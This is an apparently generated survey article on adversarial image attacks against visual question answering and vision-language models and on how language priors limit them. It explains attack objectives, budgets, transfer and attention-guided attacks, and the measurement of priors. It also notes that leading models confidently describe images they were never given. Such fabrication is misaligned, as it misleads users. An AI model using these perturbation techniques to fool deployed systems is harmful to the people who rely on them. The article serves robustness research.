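# Adversarial attacks on visual question answering models and the role of language priors

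## How visual question answering models work and what an adversarial image is

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering an ordinary-language question about an image. An adversarial attack on a VQA model alters the image slightly so that the model's answer changes. In the hardest version, the attacker chooses the new answer in advance. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017) carried out the founding study of such attacks, *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*. They could make the models give most of the answers they chose, but a few answers failed with every method they tried. They attributed these failures to a language prior, which is the model's tendency to favour certain answers to a question whatever the image shows. Understanding why the failures need explaining requires knowing how the models compute an answer and how easily attackers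 had already fooled plain image classifiers.

### The task

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the open-ended form of the task and presented a dataset of 204,721 photographs, with three questions for each photograph and ten human answers to each question. One photograph comes with the questions "What color are her eyes?" and "What is the mustache made of?" These questions concern different parts of the image and call for different kinds of answer, the first a colour and the second a material or object. An answer is compatible with a question if it is the kind of answer the question calls for, even if it is false. For example, "green" is a compatible answer to the question about her eyes whatever colour they are, but "seven" is not.

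About 89 percent of people's answers to these questions are a single word, so Agrawal and colleagues could score a model by exact match. The model's answer earns full marks if at least three of the ten people gave the same answer, and a third of a mark for each person if fewer did.

### Models that pick from a list

Because the same short answers recur thousands of times, a VQA model can treat question answering as classification. It picks an answer from a fixed list, typically the 3,000 most frequent in the training data, rather than composing one. Xu and colleagues attacked two models of this type that scored about equally well but had very different internal structures.

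Fukui, Park and colleagues (2016), in *Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling for Visual Question Answering and Visual Grounding*, built the first of these models, known as MCB, and won the 2016 VQA challenge with an ensemble of seven such models. MCB passes the photograph, resized to 448 by 448 pixels, through ResNet-152, a 152-layer network already trained to name the objects in photographs. The output is a grid of features, with a long vector of numbers for each region of the picture. A recurrent network processes the question word by word and turns it into a vector of 2,048 numbers.

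The model then combines the image and question vectors. Earlier systems added them or multiplied them element by element. Fukui and colleagues wanted to multiply every number in one vector by every number in the other, but a layer connecting all those products to 3,000 answers would need 12.5 billion weights. Their method, multimodal compact bilinear pooling (MCB), approximates the full product by scattering each vector at random over 16,000 slots and combining the results, which keeps most of the benefit at a manageable size.

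MCB fuses the question with image features twice because it also uses attention, a set of weights over the regions of the image. The model first fuses the question with the features of each region and uses the result to compute that region's weight. The weights sum to one. The model then fuses the question with the weighted sum of the region features, which represents the whole image. For the mustache question, a well-trained model should put most of the weight on the area around the mouth. In a comparison by Fukui and colleagues, attention raised accuracy from 59.8 to 62.5 percent.

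The last layer gives each answer on the list a raw score, called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model chooses from one list of answers shared by all questions and returns the one with the highest probability. The softmax gives every answer on the list some probability, because an exponential is never zero. The architecture therefore allows answers that don't fit the question, such as "seven" for a question about eye colour, and only training makes them improbable.

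Training adjusts the model to lower the cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 3,000 answers has a cross-entropy of about 8.0, and one that gives the correct answer a probability of 90 percent has a cross-entropy of about 0.1. An attacker can calculate the cross-entropy for a different answer and lower it by changing the image instead of the model.

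MCB sends every question through the same network. The second model, N2NMN, assembles a network for each question out of small reusable modules. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, trained it to predict the layout of modules from the question alone. For "What object is next to the table?" a suitable layout is describe(relocate(find())). The "find" module produces an attention map over the image, ideally centred on the table. "Relocate" turns this into a map of the area beside it, and "describe" uses the image features there to score all the possible answers. A "how many" question would end in "count", which computes its scores from the attention map without going back to the image features. (The names express what Hu and colleagues hoped each module would do. They did not restrict what it learned.)

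N2NMN and MCB both use image features from ResNet-152, and they scored 64.9 and 64.7 percent on the VQA benchmark. But the question has more influence in N2NMN, because it determines which computation runs and is also an input to it. Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether that would make the model harder to attack.

### Models that write their answers

The models in use in 2026 are generative vision-language models, which write an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time instead of choosing it from a list. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, describe the usual parts: an image encoder extracts features, a projector maps them into the space in which the language model represents words, and the language model generates text from the result and the user's prompt.

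Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B in *Corrupted but Correct*. The model's encoder cuts a 448-by-448 image into 1,024 patches and processes them in 32 successive blocks. The projector merges each two-by-two group of patches, which leaves 256 visual tokens. These sit in the language model's context like any other token embeddings (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). After 28 more layers, a softmax over a vocabulary of 152,064 entries gives the probability of the next token.

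So the softmax is still there, but it now ranges over tokens instead of answers. The probability of a whole answer is a product:

p(answer) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × p(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …

Each factor also depends on the image and the question. An attacker who wants a particular sentence must make the model produce each of its tokens in order, whereas attacking MCB required controlling only one choice.

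LLaVA, an open model from 2023, made this pipeline standard, and the InternVL and Qwen-VL series then adopted it, according to *From Pixels to Words* (2026). Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) write in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* that most modern multimodal models still use a pretrained encoder. Small models for local use, such as the InternVL3, Ministral 3 and Gemma 4 E2B models tested in *Same Answer, Different Evidence* (2026), also pair an encoder with a language model. At a much larger scale, the experiment in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) used a projector of 50 million parameters to join a 400-million-parameter encoder to a 743-billion-parameter language model. The language model is usually much larger than the encoder. In the four models that Zini and colleagues attacked, the encoder holds between 1.6 and 18 percent of the parameters.

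Flamingo and similar models add layers to the language model that let it draw on the image features. *MemVLN* (2026) contrasts this design with LLaVA's projection. Some recent models have no visual encoder. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) counts Gemma 4 12B among them; it feeds patches of pixels to the language model through a light embedding layer. All these designs keep what an attacker needs most, a differentiable path from the pixels to the output. An attacker can use this path to calculate how a small change in any pixel would change the probability of any token.

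### Adversarial images

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would make an image classifier mislabel an image it had labelled correctly. They found a barely visible change that worked for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They called the altered images adversarial examples. In one set, a network labelled altered photographs of quite different things "ostrich", though each looked almost identical to its original.

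Random noise harms a classifier's accuracy much less than changes calculated to fool it. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51 percent right. Calculated changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, distinguish untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model's output is wrong in any way, from targeted attacks, which succeed only if the model gives the output the attacker chose. In VQA, the target is a question paired with the answer the attacker wants, and the source image is the unaltered image the attack starts from.

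Targeted attacks can be far harder than untargeted ones. Zini and colleagues let each colour value change by up to 5 percent of its range. Their untargeted attacks changed the meaning of the model's description in at least 93 percent of cases on all four models. Their targeted attacks, which tried to make the model give the description of another, randomly chosen image, succeeded in between 2 and 41 percent of cases.

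Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients, which are unavailable in a black-box attack. Black-box attacks can still succeed because an image made against one model often fools another. Of 100 adversarial images that Xu and colleagues made against MCB, 79 also fooled N2NMN, and 60 of 100 made against N2NMN fooled MCB. They attribute this to the ResNet-152 features that both models use. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) used the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3 to alter an image of a pale, slender mushroom. The 14-billion-parameter version, accessed over the internet, then described the altered image as a cluster of morels.

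The perturbation budget is the limit on how much an attack may change the image, and the number means little unless the distance measure is also given. The most common budget today limits the maximum change per pixel. Image files store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 lets every colour value change by up to 16, about 6 percent of the full range.

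Xu and colleagues instead used the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared change across all values. They allowed an error of up to 20 on the 0–255 scale, and their images averaged below 10. This measure limits the overall change, but individual pixels can still change a lot. An attacker could reach an error of 20 by shifting one percent of the values by 200 each and leaving the rest unchanged, which a limit of 16/255 would rule out. Staying within either kind of limit does not guarantee that the change is invisible. At 8/255, the noise in the images of *Decoder-as-a-Probe* is visible where the picture is blurry.

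The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model's output meets the attacker's goal, so it depends on how strictly that goal is defined. Xu and colleagues required the exact target answer, so they counted a failure when the target was "to left" and both models answered "left". Zini and colleagues used a second language model to judge whether two descriptions had the same meaning, a test that is looser in some ways and less predictable.

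### The expectation that every label is reachable

By 2017 there was good reason to think that a capable white-box attacker could get any label from any image. Carlini and Wagner ran targeted attacks on Inception v3, a classifier with 1,000 labels, and succeeded every time, even when the target was the hardest of 100 random labels for each image. They wrote that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel was enough to produce any label. The changes they measured were slightly larger, averaging about 1.5 steps out of 255 for a random label and 2.5 for the hardest, but still far too small to see.

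The expectation applies to undefended models. Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, report that an attack with a budget of 1/255 cuts the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, from 87 to 1 percent on a dataset of pet breeds. The best defence in their comparison keeps it at 77 percent under the same attack. Those attacks were untargeted. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates close to 100 percent for targeted attacks that make LLaVA, with its standard CLIP encoder, produce chosen captions. An encoder hardened by an earlier method gave partial protection at small budgets but largely failed at 8/255. Zini and colleagues had much lower targeted success rates, but they ran only 50 steps and used gradients from the encoder alone, so their targets may still have been reachable.

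For each of their two VQA models, Xu and colleagues found a question and answer that they could not force from any of 5,000 source images. This is surprising because a classification-style VQA model is an image classifier with 3,000 labels once the question is fixed, and a 448-by-448 colour image gives the attacker 602,112 numbers to adjust. With that much freedom, we would expect an attacker to be able to force any answer on the list, even "seven" for a question about the colour of a woman's eyes.

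## How an attack aims for a chosen answer

In a targeted attack on a VQA model, the attacker has a source image x, a question Q and a target answer t, and looks for an altered image x* that meets two conditions:

f(x*, Q) = t  and  d(x*, x) ≤ B

Here f(x*, Q) is the answer the model returns for the altered image, d is the distance between the two images, and B is the perturbation budget. Xu and colleagues use this definition, with the root-mean-square error as the distance and a budget of 20.

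The definition does not require the question to suit the source image. An attacker could start from a photograph of a kitchen and try to make the model answer "baseball" to "What sport is this?" The definition also does not require the model to be confident. The target only needs a higher probability than each of the other 2,999 answers, which in principle could be barely above 1 in 3,000. For this reason, Xu and colleagues report both the success rate and the adversarial probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the target on the altered image.

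The model's answer stays the same through most small changes to the input and then switches abruptly, so it doesn't show which changes bring the target answer closer. The probabilities behind the answer change smoothly, so attacks minimise an objective, a single number calculated from those probabilities and the distance from the original input.

### The three terms of the objective

The objective of Xu and colleagues is

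−log p(t) + λ₁ · [r ≠ t] · (log K + log p(r)) + λ₂ · max(0, d(x*, x) − B + ε)

where r is the answer the model currently gives, p(t) and p(r) are the probabilities of the target and of that answer, and K is the number of answers on the list. The bracket [r ≠ t] equals 1 while the model gives some other answer and 0 once it gives the target. The logarithms are natural.

The first term is the cross-entropy for the target, which falls as the target becomes more probable. The second term falls as the current answer, which may be correct, becomes less probable. The third term is a distance penalty that stays at zero until the image comes within a margin ε of the budget. Xu and colleagues set λ₁ to 1, λ₂ to 10 and ε to 2. With a budget of 20, the penalty begins at a distance of 18 and rises by 10 for every further unit.

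Some illustrative figures show how the terms compare. Suppose the list has 3,000 answers, the target has a probability of 0.0001, the leading wrong answer has a probability of 0.042, and the image is at a distance of 10 from the source. Then the terms are:

- target: −log 0.0001 ≈ 9.2
- leading wrong answer: log 3,000 + log 0.042 ≈ 8.0 − 3.2 = 4.8
- distance: 10 × max(0, 10 − 20 + 2) = 0

The total is about 14.0. None of it comes from the distance, so the next step can move the image further from the source without a penalty.

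The first term alone would raise the target's probability. The second term concentrates the downward push on the leading rival. Cross-entropy alone pushes down every rival's logit in proportion to that rival's probability, so in the example it pushes the leading answer down with a strength of only 0.042. Adding the second term raises that strength to 1, equal to the upward push on the target, and cancels the pushes on the other 2,998 answers. The algorithm updates r at every step, so if a different wrong answer takes the lead, the push moves to that one.

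The cancellation also gives a simpler way to write the first two terms. When λ₁ is 1 and the model has not yet given the target, they add up to

log K + z(r) − z(t)

where z is the logit. The constant log K has no effect on the gradient, so the attack is simply closing the gap between two logits. In the example the gap is log(0.042 / 0.0001), or about 6.0.

### The search

The algorithm runs as follows:

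1. Add random noise between −20 and 20 to the source image.
2. Run the model on the image and the question to get the current answer r.
3. If r is the target and the search has passed 50 steps, stop and return the image.
4. Otherwise, calculate the gradient of the objective, adjust the image to lower it, and go back to step 2.
5. After 1,000 steps, give up and return the last image.

Xu and colleagues made the adjustments with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each value separately. They also tried plain stochastic gradient descent and RMSProp, another adaptive method, but Adam always gave the best success rate. Because a search can get stuck in a poor region, they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result.

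The 50-step minimum raises the target answer's probability on successful images. An easy target may become the model's top answer after a few steps. From then until step 50, the second term is zero and the first term keeps raising the target's probability. On 100 targets that Xu and colleagues picked by hand to be plausible but false, the adversarial probability was almost always above 0.7.

Step 3 checks the answer but not the distance, so the penalty has to keep the returned image within the budget. Xu and colleagues prove two theorems about when the penalty is strong enough.

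### The two theorems

**Theorem 1.** The second term of the objective is never negative.

*Proof.* If the model gives the target, the term is zero. If it gives another answer r, then r has the highest probability on the list. The K probabilities sum to one, so the highest is at least 1/K. So log p(r) ≥ −log K, and log K + log p(r) ≥ 0.

**Theorem 2.** Let p₀(t) be the target's probability on the source image. If

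λ₂ε > −log p₀(t) + λ₁ log K

then the image that minimises the objective is within the budget.

*Proof.* Suppose the minimising image were at a distance greater than B. Its penalty would be greater than λ₂ε, and the other two terms cannot be negative, so its objective would also be greater than λ₂ε. The unaltered source image is at distance zero, so it has no penalty. Its first term is −log p₀(t), and its second is at most λ₁ log K, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. By assumption these add up to less than λ₂ε, so the source image would have a lower objective than the minimising image, which is a contradiction.

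The published settings do not satisfy the condition for every target. The left side is 10 × 2 = 20. On the right, λ₁ log K is about 8.0 for a list of 3,000 answers, so −log p₀(t) must be below about 12.0. This means the target must start with a probability above e⁻¹², or about 0.000006. (This threshold is calculated from the paper's formulas. Xu and colleagues do not report it.) A target that starts at 0.0001 meets the condition, since 9.2 + 8.0 is 17.2. But an answer that makes no sense for the question could easily start below 0.000006, and the guarantee can fail for such targets. The main text describes ε as a value calculated from the other quantities, which would avoid this problem, but the appendix lists a fixed value of 2.

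The lapse probably matters little. Any image beyond the budget has an objective above 20, so it could be the minimum only if every image within a distance of 18 also had an objective above 20. By the same formulas, the model's leading answer would then have to be at least 160,000 times as probable as the target on all of those images. A lapse would also help the attacker, because the algorithm would accept an image that had gone over the budget, so it cannot explain why every attempt failed for some targets.

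A more basic limitation is that Theorem 2 concerns the exact minimum, which gradient descent only approximates. The algorithm also stops at the first image that gives the target after 50 steps, and that image may not be near the minimum. The direct evidence that the images stayed close to their sources is their average distance of less than 10. That figure is slightly puzzling because the starting noise alone has a root-mean-square error of about 11.5 if it is independent for each colour value, and the objective does not draw the image back towards the source at distances below 18. The experiments may have used weaker starting noise than the printed algorithm.

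### The contrast with the Carlini-Wagner attack

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides gradient-based attacks into two families. Fixed-budget attacks look for the most damaging change within a set distance of the original input, and minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest change that works. Xu and colleagues' attack has the same aim as fixed-budget attacks, but it enforces the budget with a penalty. Their baseline, the earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner, is a minimum-norm attack.

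Carlini and Wagner minimise

d(x*, x) + c · max(z(r) − z(t), −κ)

where r is now the highest-scoring answer other than the target. They run the attack with many values of the weight c, using a binary search to find the smallest that succeeds, because a small c puts the most emphasis on keeping the change small. They chose the gap between logits after comparing seven losses. On handwritten digits, cross-entropy also succeeded every time but needed larger changes, with an average distance of 4.35 against 3.47 for a random target. The second term of Xu and colleagues turns cross-entropy into this better loss, as they point out themselves.

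The two attacks differ most after the target has taken the lead. The parameter κ sets how far ahead the target must get. Carlini and Wagner set it to zero, which is still the usual choice according to *DASH* (2025). The second part of their objective is then zero once the target leads, and only the distance remains, so the search moves the image back towards the source until the target is barely ahead. The attack of Xu and colleagues treats all distances below 18 equally, so it can keep changing the image within that limit to make the target more probable.

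To apply the Carlini-Wagner attack to VQA, Xu and colleagues gave the distance a fixed weight of 0.1, which they chose by trying several values. The two penalties compare as follows:

| Distance from the source | Penalty in the attack of Xu and colleagues | Penalty in their Carlini-Wagner baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 18 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 70 | 2.5 |

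The baseline's penalty keeps growing with distance from the source, but it is mild. In the example above, closing the logit gap of 6.0 would offset the penalty for a distance of up to 60. The penalty is therefore unlikely to explain why the baseline failed on hard targets.

(The appendix prints the baseline's loss with the two answers the wrong way round. As printed, the loss would be zero whenever the model gave a wrong answer, and the attack would never move towards the target. The baseline in fact succeeded on most targets, so this is almost certainly a misprint.)

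Xu and colleagues present their attack as an improvement in both success rate and adversarial probability. The success rate rose by less than one percentage point on every source image in their main comparison. The gain in adversarial probability was much larger, but the designs alone would predict it, since the baseline stops pushing toward the target answer once that answer ranks first. A higher κ would have narrowed the difference. Cinà and colleagues also warn against directly comparing fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks by success rate. The experiment shows that the new attack gives wrong answers higher probability, but it offers little reason to think that the attack reaches many targets that the older one could not.

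Many later attacks use neither kind of penalty. In projected gradient descent, the attacker takes a step to lower the loss and then moves the image back to the nearest point within the budget. If the budget is 16/255 per colour value, the attacker resets any value that has moved by more than 16 so that it differs from the original by exactly 16. This keeps the image within the budget without any counterpart of Theorem 2. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Attention Hijacking*. They define the targeted attack on generative models as Xu and colleagues do, but with a sequence of tokens in place of the single answer.

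### Effects on the model's attention

An attack that aims only to change the answer can also change which image regions MCB and N2NMN attend to, because both models compute their attention weights from the altered image through differentiable steps. Attention therefore may not protect them, even though concentrating on the relevant region could make a model less sensitive to changes elsewhere.

Xu and colleagues compared the attention maps for three source images with those for their altered versions. In one case, both models focused on a stop sign in the source image to answer a question about it. On the altered image, they focused on a street sign instead and answered that the sign was a one-way sign. Xu and colleagues suggest this happened because street signs and one-way signs are both long rectangular metal plates. In another case, attention shifted from rail tracks to windows that resemble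 those of a bus.

In these three examples, the attack seems to have made the model rely on a part of the photograph that already looked something like the target. This could explain how a small change can have such a large effect, but three selected examples cannot show how often the model's attention moves, or whether it would have given the wrong answer without that move.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that an attack can succeed even when the model still locates objects correctly. Xu and colleagues attacked DenseCap, a model that outlines regions of an image and writes a caption for each. They used an objective that kept the correct regions and replaced only the captions. On one altered image, the model still outlined the plates correctly but labelled them all "a window on a building".

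*Attend and Attack* (Sharma, Kalra and colleagues, 2018) uses a VQA model's own attention to attack it. The model first computes its attention for the question. A second network then expands the attention-weighted image features, a grid of 14 by 14 regions, into a perturbation of 448 by 448 pixels. This second network is trained to cause wrong answers while limiting noise, and the VQA model is kept fixed during training. The perturbations end up concentrated on the regions the model was attending to.

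This attack is untargeted, so its success is weak evidence that an attacker could have forced a particular answer. In one example, it changed the model's answer to a question about the flowers in a vase from "roses" to "sunflower".

The attack reduced the model's accuracy from 61.1 to 33.4 percent, but the effect depended heavily on the type of question:

| Question type | Accuracy before the attack (%) | Accuracy after the attack (%) |
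|---|---|---|
| Colour | 62.3 | 12.8 |
| Yes or no | 66.8 | 37.0 |
| Number | 31.7 | 30.9 |
| Other | 41.2 | 36.6 |

Sharma and colleagues report that their version of the Carlini-Wagner attack left accuracy at 48.9 percent while adding about 40 times as much noise. That comparison is hard to trust because the baseline attack was probably not working as intended. Its reported noise was almost 0.2 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, yet it left most of the correct answers unchanged. Carlini and Wagner forced random labels on Inception v3 with changes that averaged about 0.006 on that scale, less than a thirtieth as large. Cinà and colleagues later found that implementations of the same attack can give very different results, and that some contain programming errors.

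Sharma and colleagues also observed that the attacks that distorted the attention map were typically the ones that fooled the model. Their example is a photograph with the question "what is in the top right corner?", for which the correct answer was "tree". Two of the five attacks, including their Carlini-Wagner baseline, left that answer unchanged, and the other three changed it to "coca-cola", "chips" and "pole". As with the street sign, this does not establish which change caused the other.

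Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) directly measured the link between attention and vulnerability in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*. They took a single gradient step in one region of an image at a time and recorded how much the attack's loss changed. Steps in regions with more attention changed the loss more. They then altered the most-attended region and found that attention tended to shift to the regions that had ranked next, with a correlation of 0.41 between a region's original attention and its gain. They found no such correlation when they altered random regions instead.

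Kwak and colleagues' attack uses this pattern by altering the most-attended regions first, then the next ones, within a budget of 16/255. Under the same schedule, altering high-attention regions gave a higher success rate than altering random or low-attention ones. Because they varied which regions the attack altered, this result is stronger evidence than the earlier attention maps that attention helps determine where an attack is effective. Their attack is targeted, unlike that of Sharma and colleagues, and it had a higher success rate than the best earlier method on all fourteen generative models compared.

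## What a language prior is and how it is measured

Xu and colleagues blamed a language prior for the targets they could not reach. The simplest definition of a model's prior is the probability it gives each answer a when it has the question Q but no image:

p(a | Q)

When the model is also given an image x, its answer distribution becomes p(a | Q, x). Suppose that, without an image, a model asked "What color are the bananas?" gives "yellow" a probability of 90 percent and "green" 5 percent. If the model combined this prior with the image by Bayes' rule, a photograph of green bananas would change the answer to "green" only if the visual evidence favoured "green" over "yellow" by more than 18 to 1.

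A language prior, such as expecting the answer "blue" to "What color is the sky?", is reasonable provided the image can change that expectation, according to *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee, 2018). The model is at fault when the image contradicts the prior and it still gives the answer the prior favours. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) calls this prior override. Some papers use "language prior" for both the expectation and the fault, so they do not always measure the same thing.

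### Four things the term covers

The term also covers several things with different origins. One is the answer frequencies of a dataset, which exist before anyone trains a model. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues note in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2018) that "tennis" is the most frequent answer in the VQA dataset to questions that begin "what sport". A rule that always gives the most frequent training answer for a question's opening words scores 35 percent on that dataset.

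A model learns tendencies from these frequencies but doesn't simply copy them. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that SAN, an attention-based model, answered "blue" to questions about the colour of a dress even more often than that answer appeared for such questions in its training data.

Knowledge of answer types is the expectation that a colour question takes a colour and a "how many" question takes a number. It makes "seven" a less likely answer to a question about eye colour, but it doesn't make brown more likely than green.

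A language model learns world knowledge from text before being connected to an image encoder. This knowledge can make a model expect bananas to be yellow even if no VQA dataset mentions them. The classification-style models of 2017 had much less of it because they contained no large language model. In generative models, it mixes with tendencies learned from image data. *Eyes on VLM* (2026) separates the two by comparing Qwen3-VL-8B, run without images, with the text-only model Qwen3-8B on questions about where people are looking. Both scored near chance, but their guesses had quite different biases, which suggests that training with images had changed the prior.

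### Hallucination and class imbalance

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement in a model's output, while a prior is one possible cause of an output. Either can occur without the other. If a model ignores a picture of ripe bananas and answers "yellow" from its language prior, the answer is still correct. A model that mistakes a shadow for a dog has hallucinated, but the cause may be poor image recognition rather than a prior.

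In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in which models answer questions about images they were never given. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants confidently described the missing images more than 60 percent of the time. Asadi and colleagues distinguish this from hallucination because the model invents the whole input instead of a detail, and because its answer can be entirely correct.

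A language prior resembles class imbalance. An image classifier trained mostly on pictures of dogs will tend to answer "dog" when a picture is unclear. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, call an uneven overall distribution of answers a static bias, and an uneven distribution of answers given the question a conditional bias. A language prior is conditional, so the model favours different answers when it is asked a different question about the same image.

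For a fixed question, a VQA model's prior looks much like class imbalance in an ordinary image classifier. But the classifier has training examples for every label, while the VQA model's training data probably contains no colour question whose correct answer is "seven".

### Three hard cases

Agrawal and colleagues give an example in which SAN answered "yellow" for an image of green bananas. Both green and yellow are colours, so knowledge of answer types cannot explain the mistake. It could come from a tendency learned from the dataset, from poor colour recognition or, in a generative model, from world knowledge. One wrong answer therefore cannot establish that a prior was responsible. Asking the question without the image, and testing in another way whether the model can recognise the green, would help narrow down the cause.

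When a model answers "tennis" to any question about sport, the bias almost certainly comes from the dataset, since nothing about the world makes tennis the default. The photographs come from Flickr and show what people there like to upload. Teney and colleagues observe that they include a surprising number of people surfing and playing Wii. A model trained on other photographs would probably default to a different sport.

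Models of that period also tended to answer "2" to "how many" questions, whatever the object. Knowledge of answer types correctly leads the model to give a number, and a learned tendency leads it to give 2. For a question about how many legs a dog has, world knowledge would suggest 4. *CounterCount* (2026) tests this last kind of expectation with images that show an unusual number of ears or wheels.

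Counting tasks can also show where the definition is too narrow. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar subjects, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. The best models of the time counted correctly in only 17 percent of cases on average. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, so the picture was partly triggering the models' expectation of the usual count. If the question mentions only "stripes", p(a | Q) is not conditioned on the logo and would miss this effect.

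### Blind models

The oldest measure is the accuracy of a question-only or "blind" model, which learns from questions and answers without any images. Agrawal and colleagues report these accuracies on the original VQA dataset, in percent:

| Method | All questions | Yes or no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer for the opening words | 35.1 | 71.3 | 31.9 | 8.9 |
| Blind model | 48.2 | 79.1 | 33.7 | 28.8 |
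| MCB, with images | 61.0 | 81.6 | 34.6 | 52.2 |

MCB, one of the two models that Xu and colleagues attacked, beat the blind model by less than one point on number questions and by 2.6 points on yes-or-no questions. Access to the images made a large difference only on the other types of question.

A blind model's accuracy measures how well a dataset's answers can be predicted from the questions alone. It is a lower bound, since a better blind model might predict more of them. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. It outscored every leading multimodal model they tested, and it outscored human radiologists by more than ten percent on average. This is a serious problem for the benchmark, but it does not establish that the multimodal models used the same clues, because a model could match a blind model's score while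 examining every image.

### Changing the answer frequencies

The usual training and test sets have similar answer frequencies, so a model that learns to answer "tennis" to questions about sports will also gain points on the test set by doing so. Agrawal and colleagues rearranged the data to remove this advantage. They grouped questions with the same opening words and the same answer, such as all the "What color is the" questions with the answer "white", and put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. In the resulting dataset, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), the most common answer to questions about sports is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

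MCB's accuracy fell from 61.0 percent on the original dataset to 34.4 percent on VQA-CP. The accuracy of a modular network similar to N2NMN fell from 54.8 to 29.6 percent, even though its design separates the steps of reasoning. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that the network learned the priors through an extra component that encodes the whole question.

Teney and colleagues found a serious flaw in how researchers used VQA-CP. Answers that are common in training are rare in the test set, and vice versa, so a model can do well by favouring answers that were rare in training. They wrote a program that ignored the image and guessed at random, weighted towards those answers. It scored 83 percent on yes-or-no questions and 49 percent on number questions, higher than any published method they compared, and almost zero on other questions. Many researchers had also tuned their methods on the test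 set, which makes it easy to exploit the reversal by accident.

Another limitation of VQA-CP, which matters more for explaining failed attacks, is that it changes the frequencies only among compatible answers. Colour questions have colours as answers in both the training and test sets, so a model can rely on its knowledge of answer types without lowering its VQA-CP score.

### Training against priors

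Agrawal and colleagues also built a model, GVQA, that separates recognising what is in the image from deciding what kind of answer the question takes. One part of GVQA takes the question without its opening words and lists the concepts it finds in the relevant region of the image. Another part takes the whole question and predicts which of 50 clusters, such as colours, the answer belongs to. The model then combines the two outputs. For the green bananas, it recognised "bananas", "green", "many", "food" and "50", and answered "green", the only colour among them.

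GVQA's design keeps the knowledge of answer types but makes it harder for the model to learn a default answer for each question type. GVQA scored 39.2 percent on VQA-CP, compared with 26.9 percent for SAN, the model it extends. On the original dataset, where priors help, it scored 4.7 points lower than SAN.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues left the architecture alone and changed the training. They added a small adversary network that tries to predict the answer from the main model's question vector alone. The main model then learns to minimise

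L(VQA) − λ · L(question only)

where the first term is its own cross-entropy and the second is the adversary's. It therefore learns to answer well while making its question vector useless to the adversary. If λ is too large, the question vector loses even the information that "What color" questions take colours, and accuracy collapses. A further term, which rewards the model for being more certain than the adversary, made training more stable.

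With both terms, SAN's accuracy rose from 25.0 to 33.3 percent on the second version of VQA-CP and fell by only 0.1 points on the corresponding standard dataset. The results for UpDn, a stronger model, are less encouraging. Its overall accuracy rose by 1.4 points. It improved from 42.3 to 65.5 percent on yes-or-no questions but fell from 46.1 to 35.5 percent on questions that were neither yes-or-no nor about numbers. Given what Teney and colleagues found, some of the yes-or-no gain may come from a reversed prior.

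### Removing the image

Generative models allow a more direct measurement, because the language model inside them can run without an image. *BTS* (2026) removes the image tokens from the prompt and uses the resulting next-token probabilities to estimate the prior. Other methods replace the image with noise or a blank picture, which still gives the model some visual input. *HumanVQA* (2026) tested models on text alone, except for a few that require an image, which it gave a uniform grey picture. Accuracy was 49 to 60 percent without the real images and 57 to 94 percent with them.

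A model's accuracy without images also depends on what the prompt says about the missing image. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks without mentioning it, and four leading models kept 70 to 80 percent of their normal accuracy on average. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. A high score without images can also come from test questions that leaked into the training data, which is a different problem from a general expectation about bananas or sports.

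*Mirage Probes* (2026) treats even a perfect match between the two answers as only a behavioural proxy, because the output alone doesn't show whether a model used the image. If the bananas in the image are yellow, a model will answer "yellow" whether or not it uses the image. The informative cases are those where the image contradicts the answer the model would give without it.

### ViSiP-Bench

*Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ViSiP-Bench, a benchmark of such cases. It has 4,500 images of rare but possible scenes, each with a question and four options. Earlier benchmarks were designed as if all models had the same priors, but Ma and colleagues found that different models' priors matched less than 80 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's prior, for example, was that dolphins are pink.

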